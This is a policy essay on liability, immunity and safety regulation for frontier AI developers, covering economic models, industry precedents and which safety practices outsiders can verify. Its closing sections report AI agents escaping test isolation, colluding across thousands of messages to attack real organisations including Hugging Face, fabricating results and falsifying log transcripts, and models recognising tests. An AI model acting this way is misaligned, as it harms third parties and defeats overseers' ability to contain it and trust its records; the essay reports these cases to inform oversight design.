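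Reinshagen finds that when liability is weak enough, the rule should demand more than the ideal amount of A if A and B are substitutes, and less if they are complements. A regulator who can't get B has to rely on A if A can replace it, but has less use for A if A needs B to work. The substitutes example with a share of 0.2 follows the same pattern, since the best available rule there required a practice that the ideal arrangement would leave out.

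### Taking staff away from unmeasured work

Even when A and B affect accidents independently, the same people may have to do both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of their work. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

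The paper shows that the critics could be right. When two tasks compete for a worker's attention, the best reward for the measured task equals that task's value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The best reward is lower still if measurement is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk, and it is sometimes zero. For example, if a home renovation is worthless without attention to detail that the owner can't measure, the best contract offers no bonus for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to measure.

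The first table adds the costs of A and B, which assumes that running the tests takes nobody away from investigating the results. Suppose instead that the same engineers do both, and that B costs $1.6 million when the firm also has to take A. B still saves the firm only $1.5 million, so the firm drops it. Society's cost is then $9 million under the rule and liability together, compared with $8 million under liability alone. It would be $7.6 million if the firm took both precautions, so the rule does harm even though it requires a practice that belongs in the ideal arrangement.

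Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, which suggests a partial remedy. If a separate team or an outside contractor ran the required tests, the senior engineers could go on investigating at the old cost. Frontier developers may find this difficult, because few people can do either job well. Alternatively, a liable share above 53% would make B worth $1.6 million to the firm.

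### Why negligence changes the result

These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a court that can observe only A can judge the firm only on A, so a firm that took A pays no damages, whatever it did about B.

With the numbers in the first table, A costs the firm $3 million and ends its liability. Without A, its cheapest option is to take B and pay damages, which costs $4.5 million. So the firm takes only A, and the cost to society is $9 million. This is the same result as under the rule with immunity, and $1 million worse than under strict liability. Adding a safety rule that requires A changes nothing, because the firm already takes A.

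Negligence has an advantage where no rule exists, because it leads the firm to take A at any liable share above 0.3, while strict liability does so only above 0.75. But once a legislature requires A and enforces the requirement, it no longer needs negligence to make the firm take A. The firm still lacks a reason to take B, and strict liability can supply one. Trout makes a compatible argument that no-fault liability generally complements the work of insurers who act as regulators.

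Courts can see more than this argument implies. Lawyers can sometimes uncover evidence of how seriously a firm took a warning, and any such evidence makes part of B something a court can judge. The argument therefore holds only for care that stays hidden even after lawyers have looked for evidence of it.

### What economists have proved about using both

The best-known argument for using both instruments comes from Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the working paper behind his 1984 article. It assumes a single kind of care that a regulator can observe perfectly, so the argument doesn't depend on hidden care. Firms differ in how much harm they could do, and only the firm itself knows how much, so a single standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, more dangerous firms take more care,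 at least until the harm exceeds what they could pay, but any firm with a liable share below 1 takes too little.

Using both lets the regulator relax the standard, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. With liability as well, the best standard depends on how much liability the firms face:

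| Firms' assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard alongside liability | Firms whose care the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability is too weak to push any firm above the standard, so it adds nothing to the rule. Shavell proves more generally that regulation alone is enough when firms have few assets or are unlikely to be sued, liability alone is enough when firms expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and using both is best between these extremes. The two-precaution model has the same three ranges, although they arise differently. Shavell's model leaves out the cost of running each system.

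Shavell then extends the model to a danger that only the regulator understands. Every accident does an extra amount of harm, which the firms put at $10,000 on average. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the firms are right and $81 if the true figure is $20,000. If there is no extra harm, the regulator should set no standard, because the firms are already too careful. A government agency with its own evidence that models are more dangerous than developers believe would therefore have grounds for a stricter rule. Shavell assumes that the agency cannot pass on what it knows because the information is too complex or technical. This assumption is hard to believe for frontier developers, who would surely understand the evidence, though some might not want to accept it.

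Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts never raising damages to make up for the victims who don't sue. Schmitz proves that if courts do raise damages in this way, and all firms are equally rich, using both liability and regulation is never better than using the right one alone. Liability then produces exactly the right care for every harm that firms can pay for. If firms are so poor that the regulator has to require more care than liability can produce, the regulator's standard determines how much care every firm takes, and liability has no further effect.

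Schmitz restores the case for using both by assuming that firms differ in wealth. The rule makes poor firms take precautions, since liability barely affects them, while rich firms do more than the rule requires to avoid paying damages. If enough firms are poor, using both works better than using either alone, again with a laxer standard than a regulator would set without liability. But if the regulator could set different standards according to wealth, Schmitz finds that it should regulate only the poor firms and rely on liability for the rich ones.

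California's SB 53 does nearly the reverse, since its heavier duties apply only to the frontier developers with the most revenue. A lawmaker might defend this by arguing that richer developers train more dangerous models, whereas Schmitz assumes that a firm's wealth does not affect how much harm it could do. But if two developers had equally capable models, the poorer one would face the stricter rule under his argument.

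Schmitz's negative result does not carry over to the two-precaution model, where no rule can take over B. In his model, the regulator can observe all care, so a rule can always take over where liability fails. Bhole and Wagner, who include unobservable care, find that letting courts multiply damages strengthens their case for using both, provided that lawmakers count the firm's expected liability costs as a loss to society. Reinshagen notes that their model treats observable care as a yes-or-no choice, so it cannot show whether a rule is too strict. The two-precaution model has the same limit.

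Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason to use both when liability is based on negligence. Firms often don't know what standard of care a court will apply, and this uncertainty leads them to take too much or too little care. A safety rule can correct the error by reducing the uncertainty, and the best rule is again less strict than it would be without liability. This argument seems to fit frontier AI, since nobody can yet say what a court would expect of a reasonable developer.

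However, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) criticise the theory in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treating its central claim as a conjecture and setting out to complete it. Schmitz adds that in this model a rule alone could always produce ideal behaviour, which leaves it unclear why anyone would keep liability. Hidden care provides a reason to do so. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another argument against relying on negligence alone. It finds that the best policy may again combine the two instruments when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk and money cannot fully compensate them, for example because they have died.

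Shavell, Schmitz, and Kolstad and colleagues all conclude that a rule should be laxer when liability is also present. Reinshagen's results agree when the required practice and hidden care are substitutes, because stronger liability produces more hidden care and makes the required practice less useful. When the two are complements, the results usually justify a stricter rule as liability gets stronger, because liability encourages the hidden care that makes the required practice useful. A developer that wants a lighter rule because it already faces lawsuits should first show that the required practice is a substitute for the care those lawsuits encourage.

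### Developers and deployers

In all of these models, one firm controls the risk. In frontier AI, a developer and its deployers can each reduce it, and a rule for one may change what the other does. Two recent models of this interaction differ on whether a weak rule can do harm.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. In the model, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no standard at all.

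Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect. The paper models one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Accidents harm the deployers through lost reputation or penalties, and both the deployers and the developer can pay for further safety training. Minimum standards for either the developer or the deployers raise spending on safety. Strict standards also cut profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper, which simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

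Tsoy finds that, without regulation, competition generally leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model to everyone else. This suggests that a safety rule would add more if applied to the developer than to deployers. Tsoy assumes in the main model that the developer is not liable and suffers no loss of reputation, but an extension that makes it liable gives similar results.

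Neither result settles the matter for catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly excludes them and studies errors that firms can reduce by collecting more training data. Tsoy's model measures safety effort by the number of training examples, so it has no counterpart to B. But one firm's effort can replace the other's, because the model adds the developer's and deployer's examples together. When the developer supplies a safer AI model, the deployer therefore gains less from training it further. This is the substitutes problem again, but between two firms.

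### What the two-precaution model leaves out

Reputation can give a firm some of the same incentive as liability. If an accident would cost the firm $40 million in lost business, B saves it $1.2 million a year even with complete immunity, so the firm adopts B. Replacing liability with a rule would then do no harm in the first example. This is probably the best economic argument for immunity, but it is weaker when the victims, like the payments company, are not the developer's customers.

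Races between developers have the opposite effect. Suppose the investigations in B delay a release by two weeks, and the firm loses $1 million of profit to a rival. Society loses little, because customers buy the rival's product instead, but B now costs the firm $2 million. The firm will therefore take B only if its liable share is above two thirds, rather than one third. A safety rule can remove this pressure for A by delaying every developer within the legislature's reach equally, but it can't do so for B, which it doesn't cover. So a race strengthens the case for a rule, and also means that liability has to be stronger to protect the care the rule leaves out.

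The model also treats the liable share as fixed, but looking for dangers may increase it. This is Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who create evidence against themselves. Suppose the law requires A, and the records from B would raise the liable share from 0.5 to 0.7. With A alone, the firm's cost is $6 million. Adding B halves the risk but raises the firm's cost to $6.1 million, so the firm would rather not investigate.

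Finally, the probabilities will change as people learn how to make models safer. If better training methods halved every risk in the first table, A would prevent $2 million of harm at a cost of $3 million and would no longer be worth requiring. A firm facing only liability can repeat its calculation every year, but a rule would make it keep paying for A until somebody amended the rule.

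## Checking the calculation against industries that limited liability

The two-precaution model predicts that a firm able to pay damages will take less hidden care when a safety rule comes with immunity. The model's numbers are invented, but American lawmakers and courts have limited liability in several industries while leaving a regulator in charge of safety. Economists have measured what happened next in some of them.

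### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the general view was that commercial nuclear power could not start without a limit on liability. The Act sets a limit and also makes sure that money exists to pay victims up to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for a single accident:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
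|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond the limit | Congress, if it chooses | No fixed sum |

The limit therefore stood at about $16.3 billion in 2025. In exchange, reactor owners take on all liability to the public. After a severe release of radiation they must also give up most of their legal defences, which brings the regime close to strict liability. Victims might still have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate the second layer and surcharge would take almost seven years to pay out in full.

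The owner of the damaged reactor pays little of this itself. Its insurers pay the first layer. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. The owner pays the same part of the second layer as every other owner, at most $165.9 million with the surcharge, which is 1% of a $16.3 billion accident. With a liable share of 1%, a precaution pays for itself only if it prevents more than a hundred times its cost in harm to the public. The owner would also lose its reactor, which is probably the stronger motive for care, and the other owners have good reason to monitor the plant because they would help pay for an accident there.

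Public safety therefore depends mostly on the NRC, which can refuse a licence to build or operate a reactor. The NRC is now loosening its rules. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 called for more efficient licensing (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the NRC has since proposed a broad revision. According to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), the NRC's chairman said the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". One change, described in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, would let owners alter some methods without the NRC review they now need, provided they had adopted an acceptable programme for checking the results. Congress has also extended the liability system to new reactors until the end of 2065. A lawmaker who copies this bargain should consider that a regulator can relax the safety rules at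 any time during the industry's 40-year term of protection.

No American nuclear accident has yet done more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance could cover. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million of the $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families almost at once, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Balch & Bingham mention almost 4,000 years of reactor operating experience by the end of 2025. If accidents above the first layer happened once in every 1,300 years of operation, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 years would still be about 5%. At that rate, a fleet of 94 reactors would have one such accident about every 14 years. We also can't tell from the record whether the limit made owners less careful, because every American reactor has a limit,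 which leaves none for comparison.

Price-Anderson is better evidence about investment. The Congressional Research Service considers its liability limits crucial to establishing the nuclear industry, and the industry still considers them necessary for building more reactors. Critics call the limits a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Media reports put the public damage from the three-reactor accident at Fukushima in 2011 above $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

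Fukushima also shows how care that outsiders can't see can fail under a regulator. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found that Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster combined formal compliance with a habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

### Medical devices and drugs

Until 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed medical devices only after they went on sale (Rabin and Picard, 2019, *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases*). Congress then created three classes of devices. The riskiest, in Class III, generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually need only show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities.

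The 1976 statute also bars states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that this clause protects the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval from many state-law suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligent design, testing and labelling among the barred claims, to the extent they go beyond the federal requirements.

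A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, the Court allowed a patient to sue the maker of a brand-name drug over its warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label. The law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle points to the text of the food and drug statute, which has a clause expressly displacing state law for devices but no such clause elsewhere. Makers of brand-name drugs and makers of devices therefore face very different liability, even when the FDA has approved both products.

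Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020 and found that litigation over devices with premarket approval fell after Riegel. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors' use of devices also changed, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to them. Neither result shows whether patients were better or worse off. More high-risk devices could provide more treatments that help patients or cause more injuries.

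Galasso and Luo also found that devices firms introduced during or after a wave of lawsuits had fewer deaths and injuries among their reported problems than earlier ones. But while the litigation lasted, typically about seven years, the sued firms were roughly 40% less likely to submit a new product in that category. Submissions recovered afterwards, and patenting did not slow down. Part of the delay may come from lawyers advising against redesigns, which a claimant can present as evidence that the original was defective. A frontier AI developer might face the same dilemma over fixing a model while being sued over it.

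*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the closest test of the model. It examines what happens when companies lose protection from lawsuits. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of medical device into a lower class. In the 1990s, many Class II devices had substantial protection from lawsuits because the FDA had cleared them. When the FDA moved a type of device to Class I, its makers no longer needed clearance but also lost this protection.

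Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that were not reclassified. Reported hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison group, and patents for the devices became about twice as likely to emphasise safety. Deaths also appeared to fall, though they had averaged only 0.2 a year per device type beforehand.

Two further comparisons suggest that liability caused the safety gains. The gains were greatest among large firms, which could not escape damages through bankruptcy, as the model predicts for firms with a larger liable share. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no protection from liability to lose, and Rogers found no change in safety. The 2015 result also bears on whether a rule adds to the effect of liability, because these makers went from facing both the rule and liability to facing liability alone, and injuries did not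 detectably rise. However, the rule was weak, since the Institute of Medicine had judged Class II clearance insufficient to assure safety.

Devices that moved from Class III to Class II kept their legal protection. Their safety showed no consistent change, although hospitalisations may have risen, according to Rogers's preferred estimate.

These results apply to products the FDA thought it could safely deregulate, such as ventilator tubing. Most of the injury figures are raw counts, though the pattern held for the 15 deregulated product types where Rogers could adjust for how often doctors used them.

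### When liability reaches the supplier

Liability can also do harm when it falls on the wrong firm. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation* that the increased risk to polymer suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but did not affect the suppliers' own patenting. Large suppliers had left the implant market because their possible liability was out of proportion to their profits there.

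A frontier developer also supplies many industries. It is unlikely to stop selling models, since that is its main business, but it might refuse customers in fields such as medicine, where one lawsuit could cost more than the developer earns from the whole field.

### Small aircraft

In the early 1980s, American makers of small aircraft faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year, some over planes they had built decades before. Two of the largest, Cessna and Beech, stopped making them. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. By 2001, lawsuits had fallen to about 80 a year. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to require regular inspections of aircraft and a review of every pilot's flying at least every two years.

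Accidents then fell, and *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) offers an explanation. Suppose an accident costs L and the manufacturer pays a share s of it. The owner then saves only (1 − s) × L by preventing the accident. Setting s to zero gives the owner the full incentive to prevent it. Normally, removing the manufacturer's liability would also lead it to take less care, and a researcher could not separate the two effects. Here the manufacturer had finished designing the plane at least 18 years earlier, so only owners and pilots could respond.

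Helland and Tabarrok studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared the change in accidents after 1994 among planes more than 18 years old with the change among younger planes, controlling for model, year of construction and the ordinary effects of age. The yearly chance of an accident, about 0.74%, fell by roughly 11%. The fall was also about 11% when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and, as expected, found no effect. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes showed a 15% fall that was not statistically significant. Tabarrok later gave the published version's figure as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

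Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok studied other precautions in accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, since the planes in those accidents should resemble the fleet as a whole. In these accidents, pilots who could no longer sue were more likely to have filed a flight plan, worn seat belts and had the plane inspected within the past year.

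The size of the benefit is less certain. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that an 11% reduction in accidents would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year, based on the number of accidents in 1993. But when they separate accidents by severity, only minor ones appear to fall. Pilots already had a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes. If the reduction was mostly in minor accidents, the law probably saved far fewer than 58 lives a year.

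The study also leaves out new aircraft, whose designers now know that their liability will end after 18 years. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) examines the market for new planes, and its findings are also unfavourable to liability. It finds that rising liability costs cut sales by 90%, leaving pilots with older planes, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which are even more dangerous. Liability could have a similar effect in AI if it made the most careful developers' models so expensive that customers chose less safe ones from a developer the courts can't reach.

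### Military hospitals

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests that do the patient little good. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured this using an American law that barred active-duty military personnel from suing over their treatment in military hospitals. Their relatives could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and both groups could sue over treatment in civilian ones.

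This let Frakes and Gruber compare patients with and without the right to sue, while allowing for differences between soldiers and their families and between the two kinds of hospital. Hospital closures on some bases also helped, because they moved patients to other hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the saving to fewer diagnostic tests.

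So liability had apparently led doctors to provide extra care that did little good. The study is weaker evidence that immunity is harmless in general, because the military still employed and supervised these doctors, who could also see fairly soon whether their patients recovered. The study could also have missed a small increase in rare errors.

### Paying vaccine victims without a suit against the maker

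Congress separated compensating people injured by childhood vaccines from making manufacturers careful. Under a 1986 statute, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first claim from a federal fund. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the law presumes the vaccine caused the injury if it is on an official list. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the FDA still licenses the vaccines.

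Careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so it gives neither a reason to improve. A similar fund for AI could compensate the payments company, but a regulator would have to give the developer an incentive to be careful. The fund would also need a list of injuries that AI systems are known to cause, and agreement on how to recognise them.

### How closely frontier AI resembles these industries

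| | Mature standards | Accident data | Expert regulator able to stop the product | Victims able to take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Long operating record, few serious accidents | Yes | Hardly |
| High-risk medical devices | Yes, for older types | Millions of reports | Yes | Hardly |
| Small aircraft | Yes | Well over a thousand accidents a year before the law | Yes | Yes, when the victim is the owner or pilot |
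| Military hospitals | Yes, for most treatment | Detailed patient records | The military controls its own hospitals | A little |
| Childhood vaccines | Yes | Extensive | Yes | A little |
| Frontier AI | No | Little | Not under SB 53 | Customers can; outsiders hardly |

The clearest difference between these industries and frontier AI is that their regulators must give approval first. A nuclear operator gets its liability limit only with a licence, and a device maker gets its immunity only after the FDA has reviewed and approved the product. SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. These precedents therefore don't support giving a developer immunity merely for writing and following a safety plan.

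The lack of mature standards matters nearly as much. *Catastrophic Liability* describes DO-178C, a detailed aviation software standard that requires developers to document their work at every stage so that the FAA can audit it. Frontier AI has no equivalent with a comparable record. Rogers also finds that lighter regulation worked better for older types of device, where engineers understood how they failed. Moving a device type from Class III to Class II had an estimated harmful effect on the severity of injuries until the type had been on the market for about 30 years, when the effect became neutral. For a move from Class II to Class I, that point came at about 63 years. Those numbers don't carry over directly to software, but frontier models have been on sale for less than ten years. This evidence gives lawmakers little reason to rely on liability alone for frontier models yet, and Rogers's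 other results are a reason to keep liability alongside a rule.

The finding that large firms respond most to liability should carry over to frontier developers, at least for harms they could pay for.

Another finding about medical devices probably applies to AI. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 categories of device report many problems in summaries that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but hidden reports had no such effect. A lawmaker who wants liability to work for AI therefore needs incident reports that victims can read, as well as reports to a regulator.

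The fall in aircraft accidents is not a reason to expect less harm to people like the payments company's owners, who did not choose to use the model and cannot decide how carefully to operate it. A developer can also change or withdraw a model running on its own servers at any time, which the maker of a 20-year-old plane cannot do with the plane, and ending the developer's liability would remove one reason to do so. The comparison is closer for a model whose weights the developer published years ago and can no longer recall. Even then, pilots take care because they may die in a crash, while a deployer whose agent damages somebody else's servers has a comparable reason to take care only if it is liable.

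The military-hospital result fits the earlier point that negligence liability favours precautions a court can recognise. But the finding of no measurable harm is poor evidence about catastrophes, because it comes from ordinary medical care, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers.

Price-Anderson's most attractive feature to copy, its pool of money, depends on having many contributors. If there were five frontier developers (an invented number), each would have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear total, and the pool would cover about 5% of the $300 billion catastrophe in the earlier example. Limiting liability to that total of $16.3 billion could even leave victims worse off, because the developer in that example had $30 billion in assets and the limit would put almost half of them out of victims' reach. A pool for AI would have to add to what the responsible developer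 owes instead of capping it. Its members would also want someone to have the power to stop a careless developer, since they would be paying for its mistakes.

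## Sorting safety practices by whether an outsider can verify them

Real safety practices are harder to sort than those in the two-precaution model, where an auditor could see hacking tests but no outsider could see investigations. An auditor may be able to confirm that a developer ran a test, but not that the test was good or that the model behaved normally during it.

A lawmaker can ask four questions about any practice:

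1. Can an outsider confirm that it took place?
2. Can an outsider judge how well the firm did it?
3. Is it hard to fake or game?
4. Does it reduce harm?

It can be easier for an outsider to verify that a safety practice took place than to verify that it works. Anyone can confirm that an office held a fire drill and time how long the building took to empty. But a manager can improve the time by warning staff the day before, and the drill saves lives only if people also leave quickly in a real fire.

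To answer these questions, an auditor may need documents, staff, logs or the model itself. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, give a similar list, which runs from organisation charts to a company's code and monitoring systems. An auditor with more access has to take less on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance partly on this basis. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Ball, Weil, Ramakrishnan and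 Trout, who disagree about liability, are among the paper's many authors, although according to a note in the paper, authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, nine common practices compare like this:

| Practice | Can an outsider confirm it? | Judge its quality? | Hard to fake or game? | Does it reduce harm? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Partly | No, if the wording is vague | Only if the firm follows it | Documents, then staff and logs |
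| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Partly | No, if the model recognises them | Only if a bad result changes a decision | Logs and the model |
| Effort spent drawing out a model's abilities | Only hours and computing | Hardly, without repeating the work | No | Yes, by making tests informative | Logs, staff and the model |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes, by trying to break in | Fairly | Yes, for theft | Documents, staff, logs and the systems |
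| Isolation of test environments | At a given moment | Partly | No, as agents find gaps | Yes, while it holds | Logs and the systems |
| Monitoring of agents | Yes | Partly | Only if agents can't alter the logs | Yes, if someone responds | Logs and staff |
| Incident reports | Yes, but not omissions | Yes, against the logs | No, as firms can avoid looking | Indirectly | Documents, logs and staff |
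| Staff reporting channels | Yes | Partly | Fairly, with private interviews | Indirectly | Documents and staff |
| Rules on internal use | Partly | Partly | No, without inside access | Yes | Staff, logs and computing records |

### Frameworks, incident reports and staff channels

Publishing a framework is the easiest practice to confirm, because anyone can read it. An auditor needs access to the company's internal operations to find out whether the developer follows the framework, and the wording may leave little to check. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Anthropic's framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some final decisions, which allows it to consult no one. Homewood and colleagues suggest specifying when the company must consult an expert. Audits could also make frameworks worse,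 since a developer that expects an auditor to check every promise has a reason to promise less.

SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that they do. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, but the final law does not require them.

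*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is more favourable to SB 53. They say the law relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while empowering government bodies to verify developers' claims. But they also think California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the choices they list for the state in implementing the law is how detailed a framework should be. That choice probably matters a great deal for verification, because even a well-staffed regulator can't show that a developer broke a commitment if the commitment is too vague.

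An incident report is a dated document that a regulator can compare with the developer's logs. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives SB 53's deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In November 2026, a panel of experts appointed by California's governor recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A shorter deadline is easy to enforce, but it does nothing about incidents the developer never discovers, and a developer that monitors its models less closely will have less to report.

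A regulator should therefore not treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has recorded 44 cases in which the big companies' agents escaped a test, fabricated results or did something their users did not want. A law that punished developers for their number of incidents would punish those that looked hardest for them.

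Staff are often the only people who know about care that leaves no record, such as whether testers kept looking after the first reassuring result. An auditor can easily confirm that a reporting channel exists, but if nobody has used it, the auditor can't tell from that whether nothing is wrong or staff are afraid to complain. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and anonymous surveys, because employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, or to protect their pay. California's panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Former employees could be especially useful because they know how the company worked and no longer depend on it for a salary.

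### Security, isolation and monitoring

Security of model weights does best on the first two tests, because outside reviewers have long inspected similar controls at banks and cloud-computing companies. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international information-security standard, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. A reviewer can also test the defences directly by hiring people to try to break in. Such a test is better evidence than a written policy, though it doesn't prove that the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

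Security reviewers can create a risk because they learn where the defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading sensitive material on the developer's premises and letting the developer record which files they open. Weight security protects only against theft and tampering. It would not have protected the payments company from attack by a model that the software company had paid to access.

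Isolation, which means keeping a model under test away from outside systems, failed several times in 2026. Several sets of agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed one such failure, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

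The best-documented case also happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had paused some tests days earlier to fix a weakness in the same environment, and it approved a restart on 7 July. An inspector who visited that day would have found a recent repair and a formal approval, but agents in the new tests were communicating by the next day.

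Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. A certificate of isolation may therefore be wrong soon after it is issued. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. A new model or a change to the test environment should therefore end an isolation certificate.

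Monitoring matters more when isolation can fail. An auditor can confirm from logs that a monitoring system was running and from staff that somebody read its alerts. To judge how well the monitoring works, the auditor could plant examples of misbehaviour without warning the staff and count how many they catch. The greater difficulty is that an agent may tamper with the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the falsified entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out more successful tampering. Logs are much better evidence if developers keep them where the agents can't access them.

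A shutdown procedure is easier to check. California's panel wants developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. An inspector can choose the day, watch the demonstration, and time it. But shutting a model down prevents harm only if monitoring has alerted someone early enough.

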